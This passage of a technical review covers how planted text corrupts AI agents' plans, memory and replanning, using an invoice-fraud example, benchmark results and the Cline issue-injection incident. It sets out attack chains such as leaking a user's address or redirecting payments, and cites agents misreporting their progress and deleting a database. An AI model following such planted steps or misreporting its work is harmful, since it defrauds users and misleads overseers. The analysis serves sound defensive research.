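Some planners read outside text before they commit to a plan. To interfere at this stage, an attacker needs to control some of that text, such as an email, a retrieved document or a tool's output, and can then change any of the four parts of the plan. Chu describes subgoal substitution, in which a plausible intermediate result changes the agent's understanding of its task. For instance, an agent asked to summarise an email thread can come to treat forwarding it to everyone in the user's address book as part of the task. *PlanFlip* (2026) tests attacks at this stage with planted text that resembles ordinary tool output or a retrieved document.

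Some jobs expose a planner more than others. The planner in the accounts office can write all seven subgoals without opening an invoice. But if the user asks the agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the planner cannot write the subgoals until it has read the messages. An agent that decides one step at a time is always in this position.

Crude attempts to corrupt a plan at this stage mostly fail. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step attacks, reports that planted commands to drop the user's task succeed 5.56% of the time on AgentDojo, even with no defence, because the commands are unrelated to that task. *AgentLAB* therefore uses a gradual attack. The planted text first gives the agent a reason to run extra searches that seem to help the user, and the search results then lead it to the harmful action.

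### While the plan is stored

An agent that works from a written plan must store the plan between steps. An attacker who can write to that storage can change any part of the tuple without having to get a planner to make the change.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) call this plan injection in *Context manipulation attacks*. They tested it on two web-browsing agents. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subgoals, compares progress with the list after every step and hands the next subgoal to a worker that operates the browser. Browser-use has no separate plan and chooses each step based on its memory of the run so far, so for this agent the researchers inserted text into that memory. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini operating the browser.

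The attacker in this study can add text to the stored plan or memory but cannot alter the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. Patlan and colleagues call this the weakest form of the attack. Although it limits what the attacker can change, many attackers cannot write to an agent's storage at all. Patlan and colleagues argue that some can, through unprotected files on the user's computer, cloud services that store the agent's context, or malicious browser extensions. They also cite a DeepSeek database containing chat records that researchers found open to the public in January 2025. That incident shows that such storage can be badly protected, though it involved no altered plan.

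The main test on Agent-E had four categories, each with 15 scenarios run five times. The inserted step was either unrelated to the user's task or written to fit its subject. The attack succeeded most often on opinion tasks, where the aim was the rather harmless one of making the agent give a particular verdict. Fitted steps succeeded in 94.7% of those runs and unrelated steps in 70.7%. On factual tasks, where the aim was a wrong answer, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. In advertising tasks, fitted steps got a product promoted in 78.7% of runs. The agent has something to check the inserted step against when a question is factual, whereas almost any verdict on the most influential gadget can pass as an opinion.

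Attacks on privacy matter more. Here the aim was to send the user's address or date of birth to an outside site, and success depended on how well the inserted text fitted the task:

- Unrelated steps never worked.
- Steps on the same subject as the task worked in 35.6% of runs.
- Chains of steps that led from the task to the leak, each with an apparent reason, worked in 53.3%.

In one such chain, a user is looking for a recipe. In the added steps, the agent finds restaurants that serve the dish, looks up the user's address to see which is nearest, and sends the address to the attacker's site. Each step seems to follow from the one before, so a planner that compares new steps with the user's goal has no obvious point at which to reject one.

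Five runs of one scenario are not five independent tests, so each category has a small sample, effectively little more than 15 cases. The 35.6% also does not match any whole number of successes out of 75 runs but does match 16 out of 45, so the privacy tests may have been smaller than the general description suggests. The ordering is more believable than the exact rates, especially because it agrees with *AgentLAB* on the importance of fit.

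A second test compared plan injection with ordinary prompt injection through web pages on 45 web tasks. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. The researchers then put tags around web content to mark it as data and added safety guidance to the general instructions. This sharply reduced prompt injection on Agent-E, but chains inserted into storage still worked in 46% of cases there and 63% on Browser-use. The tags were unlikely to help against these chains because they mark only text from the web, and the agent treats a stored plan as its own earlier work. Cruder insertions, which only shared the task's subject, succeeded in 20.6% of cases on Agent-E, whose planner offered some protection, and 31% on Browser-use.

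GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates should not be taken as current. Newer models still carry out inserted steps. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) reports that five closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 26% to 58% of runs without a defence. This single-author preprint assumes a stronger attacker, so its figures cannot be compared directly with those for GPT-4o.

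### Through memory into a later plan

An attacker who cannot write to storage can sometimes get the agent to do it. As in the earlier supplier register example, the agent saves something from planted text, and a planner retrieves it in a later session, when the original document is gone. The attacker only needs to control a document that the agent reads once. The stored text can add or remove a subgoal in the later plan, or change a subgoal's instructions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside content can make assistants built on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models save invented facts about their users.

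Some agents also store records of past jobs and use them as templates for similar ones, so a poisoned record is very close to a corrupted plan. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants records that look like ordinary successful work but include an unsafe habit, such as skipping a validation step. In the accounts office, a false record showing that last month's run went straight from matching invoices to payment could lead this month's planner to leave out the bank check.

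An agent can retrieve poisoned text without acting on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) measured the two separately on recent models. With the memory system Letta, GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved the poison in 72.21% of later tasks and achieved the attacker's aim in 46.26%. With the same planted text, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved it in 100% of later tasks but achieved the aim in only 15.09%. In another memory system, GPT-5.4-mini retrieved the text in 38.08% of later tasks and almost never acted on it (0.28%). Counting only retrievals would rank GLM-5.3-Flash as the most vulnerable of the three, even though GPT-5.6-Luna acted on the poison about three times as often.

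Restricting an agent's memory can make it worse at long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving information freely helps agents with these tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

### When the agent replans

To corrupt subgoals during replanning, an attacker must control something the agent learns while it works, such as a web page, a tool's output or a worker's report that it has failed. The attacker could then change any of the four parts of the tuple for any pending subgoal. A malicious worker has a particular advantage because it can choose when to report a failure and, as Mallick and colleagues illustrate, can use a free-text report to steer the new plan. The worker should be trusted only on whether its own job failed, but a free-text report can easily mix that with advice on what to do next.

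Replanning could also remove corruption, since the agent reviews its plan with new evidence. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that repeated rounds help much. If a corrupted direction survives the first round of feedback, later rounds are far less likely to reverse it. An attack designed to get through that first round succeeded 76.1% of the time across six agent designs and five models when the attacker could see traces of the agent's planning, which an outsider often cannot. Even so, developers can't assume that each added round of review protects as much as the first.

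### The same model in different designs

These entry points all depend on the agent's design as well as its model. In *Agent-Fence* (2026), Puppala, Hossain and colleagues tried to separate the two by running eight agent designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They turned 91 factual questions into longer research tasks and applied 14 kinds of attack gradually over each conversation. A run counted as a security break if the agent used a tool without permission or unsafely, obeyed a source with no authority, or took on a corrupted objective or memory. A wrong answer counted only if the run's record linked it to the attack.

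With the model unchanged, the average break rate ranged from 29% for a design based on LangGraph, which fixes much of the agent's control flow in advance, to 51% for one based on AutoGPT, which leaves more to the model. These averages cover every applicable attack, including attempts to run up the user's bill, not just attacks that corrupt plans. For manipulation of the planning stage, the average across the eight designs was 44%.

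That 44% is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Puppala and colleagues also list which designs broke in at least 30% of runs for each attack, and only two of the eight did so for planning manipulation. For the average to be 44%, those two must have broken in about 86% of runs or more. The figures for direct prompt injection also conflict, since the text gives an average below 20% but all eight designs are listed at 30% or above. The broad finding that design matters is plausible, and it held when they repeated some tests on a second model, but the rates for individual kinds of attack need confirmation.

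They also changed individual features to see which ones mattered. Giving agents looser permissions raised the rate of breaks from attacks on code execution from 22% to 49%, but changed the rate for planning manipulation by less than 10 percentage points. They tried removing persistent memory from two designs, which cut breaks from planning manipulation and poisoned documents by up to 35%. An accounts office could also remove its agent's memory, but the agent would then have to confirm every supplier's bank details again each month.

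## How corruption passes from one step to the next

A corrupted subgoal can affect later steps in a plan by four routes, and a measure that blocks one can leave the others open.

| Route | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A later step uses a false result from an earlier step | Correcting the result |
| History | The model continues the pattern of its own past behaviour | Taking that behaviour out of the context |
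| Restatement | A summary or memory entry records planted text as the agent's own conclusion | Keeping the source next to the claim |
| Delegation | A worker receives a corrupted subgoal and cannot see the original request | Showing the worker the request |

### The corrupted invoice run

In the accounts office, the documents worker has just read last month's invoices when the purchasing system goes down and the orchestrator calls for a new plan. An attacker has put a note in one of the invoices, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and referring to an attached notice. With this note in its context, the planner inserts a subgoal X, "take new bank details from the attached notice", before subgoal 4. The plan now has eight subgoals and an extra dependency, (X, 4).

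X could still turn out to be harmless. Subgoal 4 tells the supplier-records worker to check each account through contacts the company already has on file. If the worker calls the number on file, the real supplier will say it hasn't moved, and the attack will fail. But the notice also gives a new phone number. If the worker calls that number, or treats the notice itself as confirmation, it will return the attacker's account as confirmed.

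After that, the harm requires no further errors. The payments worker carries out subgoal 5 exactly as written and sends the money to the attacker. It sees an invoice, an amount and a confirmed account, but not the notice or the user's request. For subgoal 6, the supplier-records worker enters the new account and phone number in the register, with the date of the check. The user reads in the final report (subgoal 7) that the agent paid every matched invoice to a confirmed account and updated one supplier's entry. If another invoice comes with a similar notice, the agent may accept that notice too, because its history now includes accepting one.

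Next month, the planner writes the original seven subgoals, none of them contaminated. For subgoal 4, the agent again checks the account through the contact on file, but that contact is now the attacker, who confirms it. The corruption began in a subgoal but is now in a poisoned value, so comparing next month's plan with the user's request would not reveal it.

### How far it spreads

Suppose each dependency passes the corruption on with probability 0.8, independently of the others. This number is invented only to show how the plan's structure affects the result.

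Subgoal 4 depends directly on X, so it is corrupted with probability 0.80. Subgoals 5 and 6 both depend on subgoal 4, so each is corrupted with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Subgoal 7, the report, can be corrupted through either of them. If subgoal 4 is corrupted, the corruption reaches the report along each path with probability 0.64, and along at least one path with probability 1 − 0.36² = 0.87. Multiplying by the 0.80 probability that subgoal 4 is corrupted gives 0.70. The report is therefore more likely to be corrupted than the payment, even though it comes later.

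Now add a check that stops nine cases in ten, either on the result of subgoal 4 or on that of subgoal 5.

| Subgoal | No check | Check at 4 | Check at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Confirm bank details | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 5. Pay | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6. Update the register | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 7. Report | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The check at subgoal 4 cuts all four probabilities by 90%. The check at subgoal 5 protects this month's money equally well but does not protect the register, because the register update does not depend on the payment. If reading the register also passes the corruption on with probability 0.8, next month's bank check is corrupted with probability 0.51, whether or not this month's payment was checked.

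The usual formula for errors in long tasks answers a different question. If each of *n* steps goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>.

With seven steps and a 5% error rate, this comes to 30%. The formula uses only the error rate and the number of steps, not which steps depend on which, so it cannot show why a check belongs at subgoal 4. It also assumes that an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation for a tax task with five dependent subtasks, but only as a reference point, because misclassifying a sale can bias the later decisions on jurisdiction, rate and exemption.

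The two calculations can give opposite results, because more accurate workers make fewer independent errors but may pass corruption on more reliably. For example, a payments worker that never mistypes an account number will pay the attacker every time it receives the attacker's account number.

The links in the invoice calculation are probably not independent either. One model may carry out several of the subgoals, and whatever convinces it at one will probably convince it at the others. If a single fact decides every link, such as whether the model finds the notice believable, then either all the links transmit the corruption or none does, and all four probabilities are 0.80. If instead subgoals 5 and 6 are always corrupted together or not at all, and the corruption always passes to the report from both or from neither, the second path adds nothing and the report's probability of corruption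 falls to 0.51. The nine-in-ten figure for the check is doubtful too, because a check that catches most ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer notices written to get past it.

The plan also doesn't list every link. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the decisive error in a failed run, records links that arise from the content of the steps, such as when a later step adopts an earlier conclusion or uses a retrieved value in a calculation. The documents worker reads the attacker's note in subgoal 1 and writes the report in subgoal 7, so the note could influence the report directly, even though *E* doesn't contain the pair (1, 7).

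### False results and ignored evidence

Ordinary errors spread through later steps in much the same way as planted ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced ordinary errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and identified the earliest error in each run that contributed to the final failure. Most of the runs came from Microsoft's Magentic-One and from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of specialist agents.

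In the runs from these two systems, the error began at a median of 18% of the way through. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the faulty belief or decision and reused it. The error typically passed through five points before the failure, often moving from one agent's notes to a message and then to another agent's action. Misread observations tended to travel further than invented facts, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5.

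In one published run, which Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent's false belief lasted until the end. The agent worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Each of those turns looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know where the message went, because it makes sense to wait after asking a question.

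In 68 of the 95 runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

These counts come from a language model's annotations, which the researchers have not yet compared with labels from human annotators given the same instructions. Existing human labels marked the "decisive" error in 88 of the runs, and the model's starting point was within one step of it in 59% of those. More importantly, the sample contains only failed runs. Runs in which an agent noticed an error and recovered would mostly have succeeded and been excluded, so the study cannot show how often errors spread in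 general.

### Workers that cannot see the request

Delegation can corrupt a task before any worker has started on it. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its team a garbled question or a different one, so the agents that answered never received the real question. In several runs with this kind of fault, a verifier then approved a solution to the wrong task.

No attacker was involved, but planted text that reaches a manager could have the same effect. A worker can judge only whether it has done what it was told. However careful it is, the payments worker in the accounts office cannot tell that the user asked only for matching invoices to be paid.

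If each subgoal came with the user's own words, workers could compare the two. Passing on the whole history would be riskier because it contains the attacker's note. The user's words would not have exposed the false account, since they never mention bank details. They would be more helpful for spotting an added subgoal unrelated to the request, such as emailing the register to an outsider.

### Errors that lead to more errors

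Through the history route, a model can get worse simply because its context contains its own earlier mistakes, even if it isn't working from a false result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model has a dictionary that pairs common English words with whole numbers. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

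The researchers scored each turn on whether the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This separates the effect of past errors on the model's behaviour from errors that are simply carried forward.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the lower the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which each have more than 600 billion parameters, got worse as the share of errors rose, though they were almost perfect after an error-free history. They call the effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

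Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped other models, though an agent can do this only if the task doesn't depend on older information. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. It helped some at first, but the rechecking filled up the context window, and the thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

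A dictionary task is very different from paying invoices, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating their earlier mistakes. They found something similar to self-conditioning in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They warn that judging whether a step is correct is subjective in such tasks.

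A later study, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), used Qwen3 models of the same sizes. It inserted blocks of text into runs in which the model had to write down a counter and read it back at every step. The blocks damaged the counter far more than the work within each step, which suggests that the information carried from step to step is the fragile part.

Current models still do worse on longer chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on code for working 3D worlds. On one group of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score dropped much less when it ran inside Codex CLI. The benchmark does not separate inherited errors from other difficulties of long tasks, so it is only weak evidence about how errors spread.

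### Inheriting another agent's goal

In a real system, an agent may continue from a history that another agent produced. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a newer model takes over from a weaker one that has strayed from its goal.

The main setting is a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profits and ignore emissions. Over 30 steps, the agent receives messages that conflict with this goal, such as complaints about pollution from stakeholders who have no authority to change it. In response, GPT-4o-mini began to buy low-emission stocks with poorer prospects. All the newer models kept to the goal for the full 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

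The researchers then gave the newer models one of GPT-4o-mini's 30-step histories and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started from scratch, continued GPT-4o-mini's drift away from the goal. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder test, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profits, and the newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had handled the first phase and the first ten steps after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in that test.

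Many of the models in the harder test named the right goal and spent each new quarterly budget on profitable stocks, but did not sell the old ones. The measure of drift counts everything in the portfolio. Menon and colleagues define it at step *t* as

GD<sub>t</sub> = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*B*<sub>system</sub> − *B*<sub>misaligned</sub>) / *B*<sub>total</sub>,

where *B*<sub>system</sub> is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *B*<sub>misaligned</sub> is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and *B*<sub>total</sub> is the total budget. Zero means no drift and 1 means complete drift. Imagine that the old agent spent 30 equal budgets on the wrong stocks and the new one spends ten on the right stocks. If the new agent sells nothing, the score is still 0.75, even though all of its own purchases were correct.

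Unclear instructions explain some of this behaviour. GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully with an earlier system prompt that did not explicitly include existing holdings in the goal. Adding a sentence to include them fixed the problem for GPT-5-mini but made little difference to most other models. In one run with the explicit prompt, Qwen3-235B called two of its old stocks prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no order to sell.

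A plausible reading is that the model applies the stated goal to its current choice and treats earlier choices as settled unless something prompts it to revisit them. An accounts agent could likewise stop accepting bank details from notices but leave the attacker's account in the register.

These results also qualify the finding that thinking removes the effect of past errors. A model can score in the dictionary task just by getting the next addition right, but in the trading task it also has to undo what the previous agent did, and thinking often wasn't enough for that.

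Resistance to direct orders did not predict resistance to inherited drift. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agent one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt's goal, yet it readily inherited drift. A developer who tests an agent only with planted commands could miss this weakness.

All the runs that continued under pressure used the same GPT-4o-mini history, with ten random variations of what came next, so another history might give different results. The setting also matters, since most models recovered well from inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because the task is simpler. It may also help that the agent can reorder the whole queue at any step and that patients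 leave it, so old decisions do not pile up as they do in a portfolio.

### Following planted text through memory

The trading study gave each new model the old agent's full history. Many systems pass on a summary instead, which can omit where a claim came from. "The notice says that the supplier has moved banks" may become "the supplier has moved banks", and a later planner will read that as something the agent has established. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that condensing a conversation may also drop subtle safety constraints, and they suggest pinning the critical ones so that they survive.

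Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured where planted text stops. They put a unique random code into each injection and searched for it at four stages:

1. **Exposed:** the code appears in something that an agent reads.
2. **Persisted:** the agent writes the code to shared memory.
3. **Relayed:** a second agent reads it from memory.
4. **Executed:** the code appears in an outgoing action, such as a report sent to the attacker.

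In the main relay test, one agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to memory, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report. Every model was exposed to the injection in every run. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3 carried the code through all four stages each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote it to memory in 40 runs (95% confidence interval: 0% to 8%). GPT-5-mini wrote it in 3 of 20 runs.

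Counting only the attacks that succeeded at the end would have hidden why the results differed. With Claude as the first agent, the second agent was safe because the code never reached it, so its resistance was never tested. In a small follow-up with PDF documents, Wang and Zhang had GPT-4o-mini write the memory and Claude Haiku read it, and Claude carried out the planted instruction in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate (the 95% interval is 21% to 94%), but they show that a model can filter text well when it writes a summary and still act on the same kind of text when another agent has stored it.

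The route also mattered within a single model. DeepSeek ignored the injection in all 24 runs when the researchers had placed it in memory beforehand, and obeyed it in all eight runs when it arrived in a tool's output. In these tests, a link often transmitted the corruption every time or not at all, depending on the model and the route. An average would describe neither case, which is another reason the 0.8 in the invoice calculation is unrealistic.

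The random code makes the stages easy to measure, but a summary counts as clean whenever the code is missing, even if the agent has restated the false claim in its own words. An agent could drop both the code and the command from the attacker's notice, write "supplier has changed banks" in memory, and pass the test. Claude left out the marked instruction, but the test did not measure whether it would also leave out a plausible falsehood. The injections were also explicit and undisguised.

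The results for a keyword filter on memory writes are harder to interpret. The paper reports that, with the filter on, attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded every time in the web relay but never in the PDF relay, where each test had only a few runs. Yet it concludes that the filter works on every channel. Both relays include an ordinary write to memory, so the difference needs an explanation before anyone relies on such a filter.

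Wang and Zhang also tried to detect attacks by measuring how far the wording of each step departed from the task. When GPT-4o-mini read poisoned memory, its first two steps were indistinguishable from those of a normal run, and the difference appeared only at the third step, which was the harmful one. The delay between reading the injection and acting on it varied between models. GPT-4o-mini usually acted one step later, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's whole task first and acted up to 12 steps later.

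### When agents repair bad steps

Corruption does not always spread, because agents sometimes notice and fix bad steps. Wang and colleagues found this even among failed runs. In 11 runs, they traced the failure to a later error than the one human annotators had called decisive. In most of these, the agents had already fixed the earlier error, and a different one caused the failure.

Agents sometimes make thorough repairs. In one of the trading experiments, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from maximising profits to minimising emissions after 15 steps, without announcing the change. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept buying for profit. In one run, the thinking version detected that its holdings were the opposite of what the prompt required and chose to sell all its high-emission stocks. GPT-5.1 consistently recovered when given another agent's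 history, which shows that a model can do this reliably, at least where the right action is fairly clear.

Other repairs change only what the agent does next. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem in 29 cases, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or faulty decision, and only four removed part of it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agent repeated the same loop in a slightly different form. A sample of failures underrepresents successful repairs, but the trading agents that bought the right stocks and kept the wrong ones showed a similar pattern.

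In the accounts office, the payments worker might notice that a supplier's new account is in an unexpected country and pay the old one instead. That would protect this month's payment. But the register would still contain the attacker's account and phone number, so whoever verifies the account next month would call the attacker.

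## When a corrupted subgoal leads to large harm

Suppose planted text makes the accounts agent write every date in the wrong format. The mistake affects all seven subgoals, but the worst result is an untidy report. If the text instead changes only the payment instruction, sending the money to a new account, it affects one step but could empty the company's account. A corruption's spread is the number of steps it reaches. Its harm depends on what each affected step can do, whether anyone can undo the effect, how long the effect lasts, and how many people or systems it reaches.

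| Corrupted step | What it does | Can the company undo it? | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Misinforms the user | Yes, with a corrected report | Until someone corrects it | The user |
| Payment | Sends money to a fraudster | Only if the bank recovers the money | One payment | The company and the unpaid supplier |
| Register update | Puts the attacker's account on file | Yes, but not the payments made in the meantime | Every later run, until someone finds it | Everyone who relies on the register |
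| Emailing the register to an outsider (added) | Discloses suppliers' bank details | No | Indefinitely | Every supplier |

A step can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. The register update moves no money directly, but it can misdirect payments for months. In the earlier calculation, the report was slightly more likely to be corrupted than the payment, but correcting a report may take only minutes. A developer who decided which of the two to protect based only on how often corruption reaches them would wrongly choose the report.

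### Is a corrupted subgoal worse than a corrupted action?

Some argue that an attacker gains more by changing a subgoal than by causing a single bad tool call, because the subgoal affects more steps, the agent treats it as trusted in later steps, and the harmful act looks justified by the time the agent does it. These premises are often true, but each has a weakness.

A corrupted subgoal can direct many later calls, whereas a stray email is a single action, but an attack with more steps can also fail at more points. If an attack needs five steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack works 59% of the time. Each step also gives someone another chance to notice the attack. A single action can also be catastrophic. The Replit agent deleted a production database with one command, and a longer plan could have done little more damage to it.

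Trust isn't unique to subgoals either, since later steps can accept a false result from a bad tool call. But a worker has more reason to trust a subgoal, because it comes from the planner as an instruction the worker is supposed to follow. Still, a later step may have better evidence, as when the supplier-records worker calls the number on file and the real supplier answers. It's uncertain how often this helps. Agents mostly ignored such evidence in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but a sample of failures leaves out most of the runs in which the evidence prevented a failure.

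Whether an act looks justified depends on what a reviewer compares it with. An email to a stranger looks odd in the middle of an invoice run, but if the plan contains a subgoal to send the register to an auditor, the email is a required step. A reviewer who goes back to the user's request will see that the user never mentioned an audit, and the extra steps leave more evidence for that reviewer to find. Some harmful acts, such as a payment to the wrong account, look normal without any preparation.

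So the argument is strongest when the agent would refuse a direct request for the harmful act. If the agent would readily do the damage in one permitted step, an attacker has little reason to corrupt a subgoal.

### Gradual and one-shot attacks

*AgentLAB*, released in February 2026, provides some evidence on this. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments and five types of "long-horizon" attack, meaning attacks that develop over many turns:

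- **Intent hijacking:** a malicious user gradually persuades the agent to do something it would normally refuse.
- **Tool chaining:** a malicious user splits a harmful task into tool calls that each look harmless.
- **Objective drifting:** many small pieces of planted text shift the agent's priorities, for example from low prices to a particular brand.
- **Task injection:** planted text adds the attacker's task to the user's.
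- **Memory poisoning:** planted text enters the agent's memory and influences a later task.

In intent hijacking and tool chaining, the user is the attacker, so these are misuse rather than contamination. The other three attacks work through text from outside. For task injection, the researchers also tried a single planted message that told the agent to put the attacker's task first. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

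| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection, one message | Task injection, gradual | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78 | 96 | 92 | 82 | 93 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53 | 90 | 67 | 51 | 87 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 94 | 79 | 63 | 80 | 63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 22 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | 96 | 16 | 41 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 73 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

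(The published overall rate for GPT-5.1, about 70%, does not match its five results, which average 60%. The other models' averages are consistent.)

The gradual attack did better than the single message on five of the six models. Splitting an attack into steps adds points of failure, but can still make it more likely to succeed. On GPT-5.1, the single message worked 2% of the time, while a five-step attack in which each step works 74% of the time succeeds about 22% of the time. Gemini was about equally vulnerable to both attacks, so the extra steps gained almost nothing, and Claude resisted both completely.

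The gradual attack also adapts to the agent's responses, while the single message is fixed, so some of the gain may come from better-written text. In separate tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, allowing extra turns raised the success rate more steeply than allowing extra rounds of rewriting, which suggests that the number of turns matters more.

The attacks also support the premise about justification. In one example, the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent. The planted text adds a search of the user's emails between the two, so that sending an email seems like the next step. This kind of attack never succeeded against Claude. Memory poisoning, in which the agent retrieves invented preferences or reasons that make a harmful request seem acceptable, succeeded against it in 39% of cases.

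Gradual attacks can be detected, however. A classifier trained to spot malicious instructions in tool output reduced the success rate of gradual task injection from 80% to 13% on GPT-4o and from 22% to 3% on GPT-5.1. Repeating the user's request at every turn helped much less, and GPT-4o still failed in 67% of cases. *AgentLAB* concludes that defences against one-shot attacks adapt poorly to long ones. That seems too strong given the classifier's results on task injection, but it fits memory poisoning better, where the classifier only reduced the success rate against Claude from 39% to 33%.

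These percentages don't measure the size of the harm. An attack counts as successful if it fully achieves the attacker's aim, whether the agent bought the wrong brand or leaked a social security number.

### Harm from endless work

An agent can also cause a loss without taking any harmful action. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied planted text that convinces an agent that its task is unfinished. The agent keeps searching and checking, and its operator pays for the extra work, though the attacker does not try to steal anything or change the answer. In effect, the text adds subgoals to the plan. Each could be sensible in another run, so a filter for dangerous tool calls would not block them.

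The researchers wrote ten kinds of text and tested them on eight models with 60 tasks from GAIA, running each combination five times. On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps as normal. An automated version, which probes a model's behavior and then writes text to suit it, raised this to 3.57 times, with a peak of 25 times, and increased token use to 3.93 times normal. Agents were less affected on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematical problems, than on open-ended ones, where there is always more to read.

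Xu and colleagues found that the average affected run cost about four times as much as normal, though they describe the danger as unbounded computation. A user may not notice that a £1 run cost £4, but the loss becomes large when many runs are affected. An operator with 10,000 such runs a day, all reading the same planted text, would pay about £30,000 extra each day. Delay can also cause harm, since an accounts agent that keeps rechecking its suppliers may pay all of them late.

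These tests used simulated tools, with results generated to fit each task. This isolates the agent's behaviour but leaves the cost with real services uncertain. A limit on steps or spending would cap the loss either way, but it would also stop some long tasks that need the extra work.

### The Cline package

In February 2026, someone published an altered version of the command-line package for Cline, an open-source AI programming tool. The incident probably began with an issue, the type of public report users file about software faults. Cline had an AI agent that sorted these issues.

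*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account. From 21 December 2025, anyone with an account on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code, could open an issue that the agent would read, and the agent could run commands. Its permissions looked modest because it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. But its job shared temporary storage with the job that built and published new versions every night. Someone who controlled the sorting agent could use that storage to get into the publishing job, which had access to the publishing credentials.

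Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, reports signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, but calls it "unclear" whether the attacker got in through the sorting agent. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, partly answers that question. He used public archives of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January with an instruction planted in its title, and he attributes the theft of the credentials to the issue's author with "high confidence".

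| Link in the chain | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text could reach an agent that ran commands | Rizwan | Confirmed by Cline |
| Someone planted an instruction in a real issue | Bargury's archive search | Strong |
| The agent carried it out | It did so in every test Khan ran on a copy of the project | Inferred |
| Someone tampered with the nightly job | Unusual failures that Khan found in its records | Probable |
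| The same person stole the credentials and published the package | The timing, and Bargury's reconstruction | Inferred |
| An outsider published the package with an exposed credential | Rizwan | Confirmed by Cline |

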